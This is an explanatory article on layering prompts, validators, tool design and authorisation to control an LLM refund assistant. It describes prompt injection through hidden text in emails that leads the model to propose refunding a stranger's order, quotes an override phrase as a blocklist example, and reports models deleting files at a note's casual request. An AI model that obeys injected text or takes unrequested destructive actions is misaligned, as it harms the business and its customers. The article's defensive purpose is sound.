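# Layered controls for reliable LLM applications: combining prompts, validators, tools and authorisation

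## What is an LLM application, and what counts as a control on one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build up a paragraph, a program or a reply to a customer. An LLM application is software that combines such a model with prompts, data sources, tools and ordinary code. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also count memory stores, monitoring and the human operators as parts of the system. The harm a bad output does depends largely on these other parts. A model that only produces text can misinform its reader, but if it is connected to email, files or payments, its errors can also lead to wrong actions,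 such as a mistaken payment.

Take a shop that sells household goods online and runs an assistant built on an LLM. The assistant answers customers, reads their emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop lets it refund without asking a member of staff, under four rules:

- the refund is at most $200;
- it falls within 30 days of delivery;
- the money goes back to the original payment method;
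- the order belongs to the customer who is asking.

### One request from start to finish

A customer writes that a $64 kettle, delivered twelve days ago, arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. Before this user message reaches the model, ordinary code puts other text in front of it. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions on how to address customers, what the refund rules are and when to hand a case to a member of staff. The code also describes each tool, which is a function that the application can run at the model's request. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The shop has one tool for looking up an order and one for issuing a refund. According to the developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's interface puts these descriptions in the system message too, so the model receives them as more text.

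Nothing in this input confirms the delivery date, so a well-behaved model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, here the look-up tool and the order number. The call has no effect by itself. The application's code reads it, queries the order database and appends the result: one kettle, $64, delivered twelve days ago, paid by card. The code then runs the model a second time on the whole text, from the system prompt to the order data. This time the model outputs a tool call proposing a $64 refund on that order. If the code executes the refund, it appends the payment system's confirmation and runs the model a third time to produce the reply that the customer sees.

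The model has run three times without moving any money. Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a teaching text, describes the same division of labour, in which the model selects a tool and the application inspects the request, validates it and executes the function. Ordinary code can still stop the refund after the model proposes it and before the application executes it, and many of the stronger controls act at this stage.

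### Why the model cannot enforce the rules

The shop can write its four rules into the system prompt. A sentence such as "never refund more than $200" changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens, and with a good model it makes a call for a $500 refund very unlikely but still possible. Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same input can also lead to a correct proposal one time and a wrong one the next. Developers can have code forbid certain tokens while the model is producing its output, but then the code, not the model, enforces the rule.

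The second difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens, which includes the system prompt, the customer's complaint, the order record and any email the assistant opens. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and badly written sites executed them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database in a form it can never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from everything it receives, without separate channels for commands and content.

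Prompt injection exploits this. The term covers any text from a user or an outside source that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The user may type the text (direct injection), or an attacker may plant it in something the application will read later, such as a web page, a shared document or an email (indirect injection). Microsoft (2025) notes that attackers can hide such text from human readers, for instance by using white letters on a white background. Someone could send the shop an ordinary-looking complaint with an invisible last line telling the assistant to refund a stranger's order in full. If the model then outputs that refund call, the injection has succeeded against the model, but whether money leaves the shop depends on the rest of the system.

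Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over outside text, and they mark outside text so that models can tell it apart more easily. Both measures lower the success rate of prompt injection attacks. But David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and Microsoft calls it an inherent risk of present models. These judgements are based on how the technology works, and neither has been proved. Whether or not they are right, someone designing a refund assistant should assume that some injections will get through.

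### What a control is

A control is anything in an application that makes a given failure rarer, less harmful or easier to detect and undo. "Mitigation", "safeguard" and "guardrail" mean much the same thing. Controls that work by the same mechanism form a control family, and LLM applications rely mainly on four families. Prompts influence what the model outputs. Validators check an output or a proposed tool call before anything uses it. Tool design determines which actions are possible. For example, if a shop's refund tool has no field for a destination account, the model cannot use it to send a refund to the wrong account. Authorisation determines who may do what to which resource. Human review and recovery supplement these four families.

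A control can stop a failure without identifying its cause. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the non-profit's widely used list of security risks, makes this point about actions that go wrong, whether the trigger is an attack, a badly written prompt or a poor model. A $200 cap in the payment code blocks a $500 refund in each case. Such limits also determine how much harm a successful attack can do. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that a prompt injection that does little in an application with narrow permissions could expose private data in one with broad access to files and stored passwords.

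Some controls are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code gives the same verdict on the same input every time, as with a rule to stop if the amount exceeds 200. Others are probabilistic, meaning that they are right only some of the time, usually because they rely on a trained model. Examples include the system prompt and a classifier that scores incoming emails for hidden instructions. According to Microsoft, a probabilistic defence reduces the likelihood of an attack, whereas a deterministic one can guarantee that a particular attack fails, even with a model inside the system.

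The two ways of drawing the line mostly agree. One exception is a filter that blocks every email containing "ignore previous instructions". It is deterministic code, but it guarantees almost nothing, because an attacker can rephrase the line in endless ways, as David C warns about blocklists generally. The $200 cap is strong because the code checks the amount, which is exactly what the shop cares about. Consistency alone would not be enough, since a cap mistyped as $2000 would be applied just as consistently but would let through amounts the shop meant to block.

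Probabilistic controls are useful because simple code cannot check much of what the shop cares about, such as whether a complaint describes a cracked kettle or a change of mind. The Frontier Model Forum adds that deterministic controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. Preventing an assistant from issuing any refunds, for example, would stop wrong refunds but also correct ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend deterministic controls wherever someone can express the required property outside the model, and probabilistic controls to reduce the risk that remains. The risk left after all the chosen controls are in place is usually called residual risk. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

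Controls also differ in timing. A preventive control acts before the failure, a detective control reveals it, and a corrective control limits or undoes the harm. This distinction is independent of the previous one, so the shop can have all six combinations.

| | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Code rejects any refund above $200 | The system prompt states the refund rules |
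| Detective | A nightly query lists refunds that do not match their orders | A classifier flags emails that seem to contain instructions |
| Corrective | Code cancels a flagged refund before the bank settles it | A model redrafts a reply that failed a check |

Detecting an error helps little if nothing then corrects it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, applications in which several model-driven components share a task. In 31% of the runs, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but the response never removed the error. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out any runs that a timely repair saved and doesn't give a general rate of repair.

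### Is it correct, and is it allowed?

Suppose the assistant proposes a $64 refund on order 7310, to the original card. A validator can check that the order exists, that the amount matches the price paid, that the delivery date is recent enough and that the call has the format the tool expects. The proposal can pass all of these checks even if order 7310 belongs to somebody else, whether the person asking is a customer who mistyped an order number or a thief who guessed one. None of the checks establishes whether that person is entitled to the refund, which is a question of authorisation.

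Conversely, a proposal can pass authorisation and still be wrong. If a customer who has bought a kettle and a toaster complains about the kettle, the model might propose to refund the toaster. Authorisation would pass because the customer owns both orders.

Wang and colleagues treat valid format and permission as independent guarantees, so a tool call that parses correctly may still be unauthorised. The two are easy to confuse because one piece of code often checks both at once. Aalto University's *Defending LLM Systems* lists them together: the arguments must match the schema (the formal description of the tool's arguments), and they must be allowed for the current user. However, the two checks need different information. To validate the refund, the code needs the proposal, the request and the facts about the order. To authorise it, the code must also establish who is asking from a source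 outside the conversation, such as the login session, because anyone can type "I am the owner of order 7310".

This is why OWASP advises developers to put authorisation in the systems that carry out the action, here the shop's payment service, rather than rely on the LLM to judge what is allowed. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, gives the same advice. Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it is third in the 2026 edition, with prompt injection still first.

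Of the shop's four rules, the one about the customer's own order is plainly a matter of authorisation. The $200 limit is too, though less obviously, because a customer may be owed a refund of exactly $260 that the assistant has no authority to pay.

### Why small error rates add up

A simple calculation shows how good a model would have to be to make most of these controls unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that a single step goes right, and suppose the steps are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Then the probability that all *N* steps go right is *p*ᴺ.

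A simple refund takes only a few steps, but a complaint that runs over several emails and orders could take 20, counting each reading, look-up and decision. If each step is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 99.9% per step, this rises to 98%. A shop with 1,000 such requests a day would get roughly 180 with at least one error at 99% per step, and 20 at 99.9%. For 99% of these requests to be free of errors, the shop needs 99.95% accuracy per step, or one error in 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half by step 69.

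Real errors are not independent, and measured success can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 episodes and reports that success fell faster than the formula predicts for most of them. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33.0%. The average across the ten models fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas a rough calculation from the short-task average gives about 34%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that the formula underestimated success for both models it tested in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

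Part of the disagreement comes from where *p* is measured. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. If one error makes others more likely, errors are concentrated in runs that have already failed, and an average over all steps underestimates the chance of a flawless run. An estimate from short tasks can overestimate that chance because it misses whatever gets worse as a run goes on. The chance of a flawless run is the product of each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded, but developers seldom know those conditional chances.

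The formula also leaves out repair. Wang and colleagues add it in a small model where a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without repair, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of catching and repairing the error, about six in ten have not failed. Halving the rate of new errors instead, without any repair, raises the share only to about three in ten. The percentages are invented for illustration, but the comparison is useful.

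## How do control catalogues sort failures and match controls to them?

A control catalogue is a published list that pairs risks or failure modes with the controls meant to address them. A team building an LLM application can go through it and strike out whatever doesn't apply, which saves some of the work of listing everything that might go wrong and thinking of a control for each item. Without a catalogue, each team would have to start again, and its list would depend heavily on who wrote it. Large organisations also use catalogues to keep track of many systems at once. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, consider a customised risk assessment for every system unsustainable in the long run, and suggest standard forms that developers fill in and a central team audits.

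A catalogue's headings affect which controls a reader finds. If the compilers file a useful control against prompt injection under another heading, a developer who looks up prompt injection will probably miss it.

### How GovTech defines a risk

Khoo and Foo's paper describes the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework from GovTech, the Singapore government technology agency where they work. Agentic systems, or agents, are applications in which a model plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, as the refund assistant does. A risk in ARC combines the system element where the trouble starts, a failure mode, and a hazard, which is the resulting harm.

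The elements include the components of an agent (the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory) and the design of the whole system, such as its permissions and logging. They also include capabilities, which are the actions the system can take on its own, such as searching the internet, running code or making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to individual tools because several search tools may do the same job, while one connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can do many, and controls written for each tool would soon be out of date.

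ARC has three failure modes:

- **Agent failure:** the agent performs poorly, behaves unreliably or pursues something other than what people intended.
- **External manipulation:** an attacker tricks the agent into departing from its intended behaviour.
- **Tool or resource malfunction:** something the agent depends on breaks, is inadequate or has been compromised.

One of the paper's sample risks is a tool that doesn't properly check the user's identity or permissions before a privileged action. The paper classifies this risk by element (the tool), failure mode (tool malfunction) and hazard (identity and access). A refund tool that never checks who owns the order would be an example.

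Crossing ARC's 20 elements and nine hazard categories with the three failure modes gives 540 combinations. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the instructions. They suggest keeping only risks that research or an industry case supports. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls, which matches the numbering in the paper's appendix. The paper's worked examples seem to come from a longer draft, because one cites risks numbered 53 and 54 and the other has 48 risks for a single system.

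Each risk has recommended controls at three levels. An organisation must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls for high-risk systems. The levels rank controls by how essential they are, not by how much they prevent. For example, logging every model input and output is Level 0, even though logging alone does not prevent failures, while human approval before high-impact actions is Level 1.

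### From a risk to its controls

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* applies an earlier wording of the register to a real system, the Agentic Fact Checker. Its six agents split a text into claims, decide which need checking, search the web and an internal knowledge base, and judge whether each claim is true.

The developers first list the system's capabilities, which include internet access and data management. They then score 35 candidate risks from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Prompt injection from malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because the system relies on web pages and an attacker could use one to manipulate its verdicts. Deleting database tables scores 1 on both scales, because the system can only read them. Six risks score above the threshold of 3 on both scales.

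The developers choose three controls for the website risk. A filter looks for prompt injection in the input, and escaping changes special characters in web text before it goes into a prompt. The third control is a search interface that returns structured results, so the system needn't scrape whole pages. The developers still expect some sophisticated injections to get past these controls and take over the checking of particular claims, so they plan to monitor the system's calls and outputs for anything unusual.

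All three controls act on text before the model reads it, so none limits what the system can do once an injection succeeds. That may be acceptable for a fact checker that only reads data, but it would be a serious omission for an assistant that can send money.

A shop that borrows this scoring method should rate the total loss that a flaw allows before someone notices it, rather than the loss from a single incident. In GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams*, a loss under $10,000 has an impact of 2, and the suggested threshold for online retailers is 3 for both impact and likelihood. A single wrongful refund of $200 would therefore be left off the list, however likely it was. But if an attacker can repeat it 50 times, the loss reaches $10,000 and the impact rises to 3. GovTech also tells organisations to adjust the scales to their own circumstances.

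### Other ways of sorting

FINOS (2026), a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a catalogue of AI risks and mitigations for banks and other financial firms. Version 3, dated 26 October 2026, groups 24 risks by the kind of problem they pose for the firm: 11 operational, 10 security and 3 regulatory. It divides mitigations into preventative and detective. The catalogue has grown quickly from the 34 risks and mitigations that Eberhardt (2025) counted in *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*. Version 2 added six risks for agents, each paired with a mitigation, which brought the total to 46.

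These headings suit a firm with separate operations, security and compliance departments, but they can split up related failures. FINOS's security heading covers data leaked into vector stores (databases that hold numerical representations of text for searching), while its regulation heading covers data leaked to an outside company hosting the model. A developer worried about customer data needs both entries.

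Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sorts the advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) into four tasks for an organisation: assess and limit risks at the start, make people accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly. IMDA treats an agent's components as sources of risk. Version 1.5, published in May 2026 and updated in June, adds an overview of structural, rule-based and prompt-layer controls, with advice on choosing among them. IMDA refers readers to GovTech's framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

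RAND, an American research organisation, starts from the controls and lists the attacks that each one addresses. It arranges its tables by the stages of a system's life, and those for the operating stage separate internal products from products for outside users. Most of the attack names come from OWASP lists.

OWASP sorts failures by risk and numbers the entries in its list for LLM applications by rank. The numbers change between editions, so older mappings are easy to misread unless each code includes its year. In RAND's tables, LLM06 means disclosure of sensitive information and LLM08 means excessive agency, but in OWASP's 2025 edition, LLM06 means excessive agency. FINOS cites disclosure of sensitive information as LLM02 in the 2026 edition, and it still cites some 2025 entries elsewhere.

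OWASP also has a separate top ten for agentic applications and a guide to agentic threats. GovTech Singapore's *Comparison to other frameworks* describes the guide as organised around the parts of an agent that attackers target, including its memory, tools and identity. It matches tool misuse, for example, with least privilege and sandboxing, which means running tools in an isolated environment.

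The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds on existing security controls. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of controls for information systems, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes overlays for five uses, including LLM assistants, single agents and systems of several agents. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. At that date NIST listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for LLM assistants or agents, so a shop can't yet use an overlay for either.

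Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort vulnerabilities and defences into eight lifecycle stages. The first four are data collection, pretraining, later training to shape the model's behaviour, and model packaging and supply. A company that rents its model has little control over these, but much more over the other four, which are retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment and maintenance.

| Catalogue | Sorts by | Matches |
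|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues (ARC) | Element of the system, especially its capabilities, combined with failure mode | Each risk with controls at three levels |
| FINOS, version 3 | Kind of risk to a financial firm | Risks with preventative and detective mitigations |
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Task for the organisation | Sources of risk with practices and case studies |
| RAND | Lifecycle stage and type of control | Each control with the attacks it addresses |
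| OWASP | Risk or threat | Each risk with mitigations |
| NIST, COSIS | Existing security control, adapted to a type of system | No draft yet for LLM assistants or agents |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Lifecycle stage | Vulnerabilities with families of defences |

### What sorting by failure mode reveals

Failure modes can help a team look for gaps. For each element, the team can ask how it might fail by itself, how an attacker might manipulate it and what happens if something it depends on breaks. ARC's own register has such gaps. Its four risks for tools are weak authentication, missing access roles, tampering by attackers and unsanitised input. None covers a tool that times out or returns outdated data without being attacked, even though tool malfunction is one of the three failure modes. A time-out could lead the shop to pay the same refund twice.

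None of the 46 risks covers a change in the model either. FINOS has an entry for this, which warns that a provider may update a model or its hidden instructions without telling customers, so that the same input no longer produces the behaviour the firm tested. IMDA's version 1.5 recommends change management because small changes can have outsized effects. RAND includes a control for reviewing changes to data, code and configurations, but matches it with attacks such as data poisoning and model theft. A catalogue organised around attacks has no obvious place for a well-meant upgrade by the model's provider.

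Putting similar failures side by side also helps a team spot duplicate controls. ARC has two almost identical controls that limit simultaneous queries to external systems, and another near-identical pair on logging system health and sending alerts. One control also calls for human approval before high-impact actions, while another calls for human confirmation before high-impact or irreversible tool actions. ARC therefore has somewhat fewer than 88 distinct controls.

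Some of the overlap is intentional. Khoo and colleagues explain that controls may overlap when they address similar failure modes or limit the same kind of damage. In the register, human approval helps with both an unreliable model and plans that overlook safety. The shop has to build that control only once, but if staff begin approving everything without looking, the shop loses protection against both risks at once.

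The Fact Checker shows how overlapping entries can distort a list of priorities. Four of its six remaining risks involve prompt injection, through a poorly trained model, an unsanitised tool input, a website or a stored file. The register lists them separately because it is organised by system element. Someone counting entries might see six different problems, though most of the team's effort was going into prompt injection.

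### What it hides

Many failures have more than one cause. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email leads the assistant to propose refunding a stranger's order, and the payment service carries out the refund without checking who owns the order. The email is external manipulation and the missing check is a tool malfunction. Filing the incident under only one of these categories would leave the other cause unfixed.

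A single named risk may need different controls for different causes. ARC's register includes unauthorised transactions, and one of its transaction controls is to ask the user for explicit confirmation. This helps when the model has misread a complaint, because an honest customer will notice that the refund is for the wrong item. It doesn't stop a customer who is trying to cheat the shop, because that customer will confirm the refund. In another of the register's controls, the agent only proposes transactions and a separate controller executes them. This works in both cases if the controller's rules are right.

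Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow an attack to fall under more than one name. In one of their examples, an attacker plants an instruction, concealed with unusual characters, in a document that the application retrieves, gets the model to reveal its prompt and then uses a tool with too many permissions. To describe such cases, they record several attributes of each attack, including its lifecycle stage, what the attacker can access and which layer of defence applies.

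They also say that the right control for private data depends on where the data is. Training a model not to memorise personal details won't help if its search function can open every customer's file. Restricting the search function won't protect a password that a developer has pasted into the system prompt. "Data leakage" is a useful heading for collecting incidents, but it is too broad to choose a control from.

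Sorting controls by failure can make interactions between failures hard to see. RAND's table for products used outside the organisation matches prompt injection with five controls: reporting channels with rewards for people who find flaws, input validation, content filters, a defined role for the model, and monitoring. None of these limits the model's permissions; RAND lists minimum privileges under excessive agency instead. A developer who looked up only prompt injection would miss one of the best ways to reduce the damage from a successful attack. By contrast, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list least privilege alongside detectors in their entry on prompt injection.

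Two capabilities can also create a risk that neither has alone. If the assistant reads emails from strangers and can issue refunds, anyone who can email the shop may be able to influence payments. Khoo and colleagues name such combinations as a common source of residual risk, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that safe components can interact unsafely when a model uses one after another. A list with one entry per capability omits these risks unless someone adds the combinations.

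Controls can also interfere with each other. ARC's logging rule helps staff investigate a bad refund, but the log also collects names, addresses and complaints that someone could steal. FINOS describes a conflict between filtering and speed. Customers like to see a reply appear word by word, but a filter may need the complete reply to judge it. The application can wait for the filter, or it can show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it, by which time the customer may already have read it.

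### Which catalogues state the limits of their controls?

FINOS is unusually direct about the limits of controls. In its entry on hallucination, the confident production of false content, it states that no reliable method confines a model's answer to the facts supplied in the prompt. Giving the assistant the shop's refund policy makes a false answer about it less likely, but the model can still mix in something from its training. FINOS also warns that system prompts are generally not a robust security control and that fixed keyword filters are less effective against subtle injections. It adds that protections for tool servers on a network may not carry over to ones that run on the user's own computer, which typically have no authentication.

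RAND's catalogue gives a reason for every control but has no column for limits, and some of the reasons overstate what the control can do. One control is to define the model's role and have it ignore attempts to change its core instructions. Doing this in a system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will stick strictly to that role, though RAND says the control ensures it.

Khoo and colleagues' main caveats apply to their framework as a whole. They doubt that any list of controls can remove every threat, and point out that a filter trained on past attacks may miss new ones. GovTech leaves teams to assess the remaining risk themselves, with a few guiding questions but no standard template. IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent when there are many. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give limits for several individual defences, noting, for instance, that a strict format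 for tool calls makes it harder to inject commands into another system but may not stop an attacker from changing the agent's goal.

The catalogues offer little evidence of how well their controls work. GovTech's comparison covers seven frameworks, including ARC, OWASP's agentic guidance and NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. It finds no formal empirical evaluation for six of them and only limited validation for the seventh. When a catalogue pairs a risk with a control, informed people expect the control to help, but a developer can learn little from the pairing about how much. RAND matches regular monitoring of interactions with the model to 19 threats, and this monitoring is very unlikely to work equally well against all of them.

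### Eight failure modes for the refund assistant

ARC's three failure modes are too broad for choosing the shop's controls. False statements, malformed tool calls and wrong arguments can all count as agent failures, but a format check that catches a malformed call won't catch a false statement. The table below lists them separately, gives data leakage its own row and adds the model updates that ARC's register leaves out. Matching each row with a full set of controls requires knowing how well the controls work, which the catalogues mostly don't establish.

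One incident can belong in several rows. If an email tricks the assistant into refunding a stranger's order, the shop should record both prompt injection and an action beyond the assistant's authority, because preventing either would have prevented the loss.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| False content | The model states something untrue | The assistant tells a customer that it can issue refunds up to 60 days after delivery, when the limit is 30 |
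| Malformed output | The output lacks the form that the code expects | The model writes "sixty-four dollars" in a field that takes only numbers |
| Wrong tool or argument | The tool call is well formed but doesn't fit the request | A customer complains about a kettle, and the model proposes a refund for the toaster in the same order |
| Action beyond authority | The user or the agent isn't entitled to the action, even if the facts are right | The assistant pays a customer $260 that the shop really owes, without asking a member of staff |
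| Prompt injection | The model wrongly treats text from a user or an outside source as instructions | A hidden line in an email leads the model to propose refunding a stranger's order |
| Data leakage | The application reveals information to someone who has no right to it | The assistant gives one customer the name and address on another customer's order |
| Tool malfunction | A tool fails or returns wrong data after a correct call | The payment service times out after paying $64, the code tries again, and the customer receives $128 |
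| Change of behaviour after a model update | A new version of the model responds differently to the same input | After an update, the assistant starts treating complaints about late delivery as reports of damage and proposes refunds for them |

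## How far can prompts go?

Prompts are usually the first control developers try, because they need no new code or training. Someone at the shop can add a sentence to the system prompt and have it apply to the next customer. Prompts can also address problems that are hard to define in code, such as an apology that sounds sarcastic. The drawback is that the model has a few more tokens to read each time.

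Of the eight failures listed for the refund assistant, prompts probably help most with false content, malformed output and wrong tool calls, since models often make these mistakes when the instructions don't say what the shop wants. Prompts can also reduce prompt injection, data leaks and actions beyond authority, but those failures may involve someone deliberately working against the shop. Prompts cannot stop a payment service from timing out after it has paid a refund.

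### What developers write in them

A basic prompt states the task and its limits, and leaving out the limits is risky. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave ten models a tool for deleting files and a system prompt that did not prohibit deletion. A stored note then contained a casual request to delete files, with a plausible reason but no claim of authority. Every model deleted files in at least 71 of 150 trials. Leong doesn't count this as breaking a rule, because the prompt set no rule against deletion.

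Examples show the model what a rule means. The shop could pair a complaint about a cracked kettle with the correct tool call, and a message from a customer who has changed their mind with a polite refusal. This is often easier than defining "damaged" in words, and the sample call also shows the format the code expects. If every example ends in a refund, the model may lean towards granting one.

Developers can also tell the model to hold back when it lacks information, for instance to ask a question if a complaint is unclear, or to say so if the order record has no delivery date. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tried eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models. When the prompt asked for clarifying questions, 47.4% of replies sought clarification, compared with 32.3% under the other prompts. The instruction had an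 effect, but more than half of the replies still didn't seek clarification.

Finally, a prompt can mark which text is data. The shop's code can put each email between special markers, and the system prompt can tell the model to treat anything between them as material to read, never as an instruction. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer measured how much such warnings help. They tested 32 model configurations on tasks where a tool returned text containing an unauthorised instruction. On average, the models resisted the instruction in 63.4% of cases without a warning, 69.3% with a short one and 76.2% with a detailed one.

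The averages hide large differences between models. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of the time. With the detailed warning, Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. A shop can't tell from a model's score without a warning whether a better prompt will fix the problem, so it has to test the prompt on the model it uses.

### Training models to rank instructions

The training that gives a system prompt priority over outside text follows an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which OpenAI's own system messages come first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's messages and the text that tools return. The shop's standing instructions have the developer's rank.

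The rule for conflicts can be written in terms of sets. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Going down the ranks, the model should set *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise. Suppose the shop rules out refunds above $200 and a customer asks for a reply in French. Some French replies stay within the limit, so the model should choose one of those. If an email then contains a demand for a $500 refund, no remaining response satisfies it, so the model should ignore it.

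Read literally, this rule would let the model follow a hidden line in an email that asks for a $50 refund on a stranger's order, because the request doesn't conflict with a $200 limit. The shop also has to state that the model must never follow instructions in emails, or that refunds are only for the customer's own orders.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions. A second model kept rewriting the lower-ranked message to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranked instruction, and Python code graded each response. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves roughly one failure in eight. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversation,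 where its win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

How well a model learns to follow an instruction hierarchy depends on which conflicts its training data includes. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's and NVIDIA's training sets had no examples in which two instructions set competing goals. Adding such examples improved adherence to the hierarchy.

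The ranks are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a fixed set of roles during training. In the shop, the order record and a stranger's email both arrive as tool output, so they have the same rank, although the shop trusts only the order record.

McCauley and colleagues found that, on average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but followed the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from a tool. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and results also depended on the type of rule. When users pushed against limits on topic or tone, models followed those limits 93.8% of the time, but they followed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. They followed limits on a tool's arguments 91.5% of the time, which is mildly encouraging for a refund cap.

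### More careful, or just stricter?

If the assistant pays too many doubtful refunds, the shop will probably make the prompt stricter. If improper refunds then fall, the model may have become better at distinguishing improper requests from proper ones, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind.

Signal detection theory, a method common in psychology, separates these two effects. Let *H* be the share of improper requests that the assistant refuses and *F* the share of proper requests that it refuses, which is its false alarm rate. The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

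*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means the assistant is better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and a lower *c* means it is more willing to refuse. An assistant that refuses 80% of improper requests and 10% of proper ones has a *d′* of about 2.12 and a *c* of 0.22. If a stricter prompt raises these rates to 90% and 20%, *c* falls to −0.22, but *d′* is still 2.12. The shop now grants half as many improper refunds but turns away twice as many honest customers.

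Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts mostly have this second kind of effect. They tested models on safe and unsafe requests from public safety tests, using system prompts that were vague, explicit, or explicit with a default action for uncertain cases. Average *c* fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed, while *d′* barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. That roughly corresponds to refusing 80% of unsafe requests and 5.8% of safe ones, up from 75% and 4.6%. The choice of model affected *d′* far more than the choice of prompt did.

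Three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence on them is limited. The result may also not fully apply to refunds. Safety training already gives a model some ability to recognise dangerous requests, but it doesn't cover this shop's 30-day refund limit. A prompt that states the limit should help the model tell late requests from timely ones, rather than merely make it stricter.

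### Company rules in the prompt

In *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026), Shang, Du and colleagues at AWS AI Labs tested prompts that supply such rules. The AgentPolicyForge method generates test cases from simulated applications with working tools and databases. The resulting dataset, PolicyGym, covers ten families of rules. The shop examples below are illustrations.

| Policy family | What a shop's rule might be |
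|---|---|
| Time windows | No refunds between 21:00 and 05:00 |
| Backdating | No return entered with a date more than 30 days in the past |
| Amount limits | No refund above $200 |
| Own-record access | Refunds only on the customer's own orders |
| Restricted tables | No changes to the audit log |
| Protected identifiers | No manual changes to accounts numbered below 1,000 |
| Data residency | No customer record assigned to a prohibited region |
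| Field masking | Nothing written in the field for sensitive notes |
| Protected flags | No account marked as locked |
| Dual approval | No goodwill credit above $100 unless the approval field is filled in |

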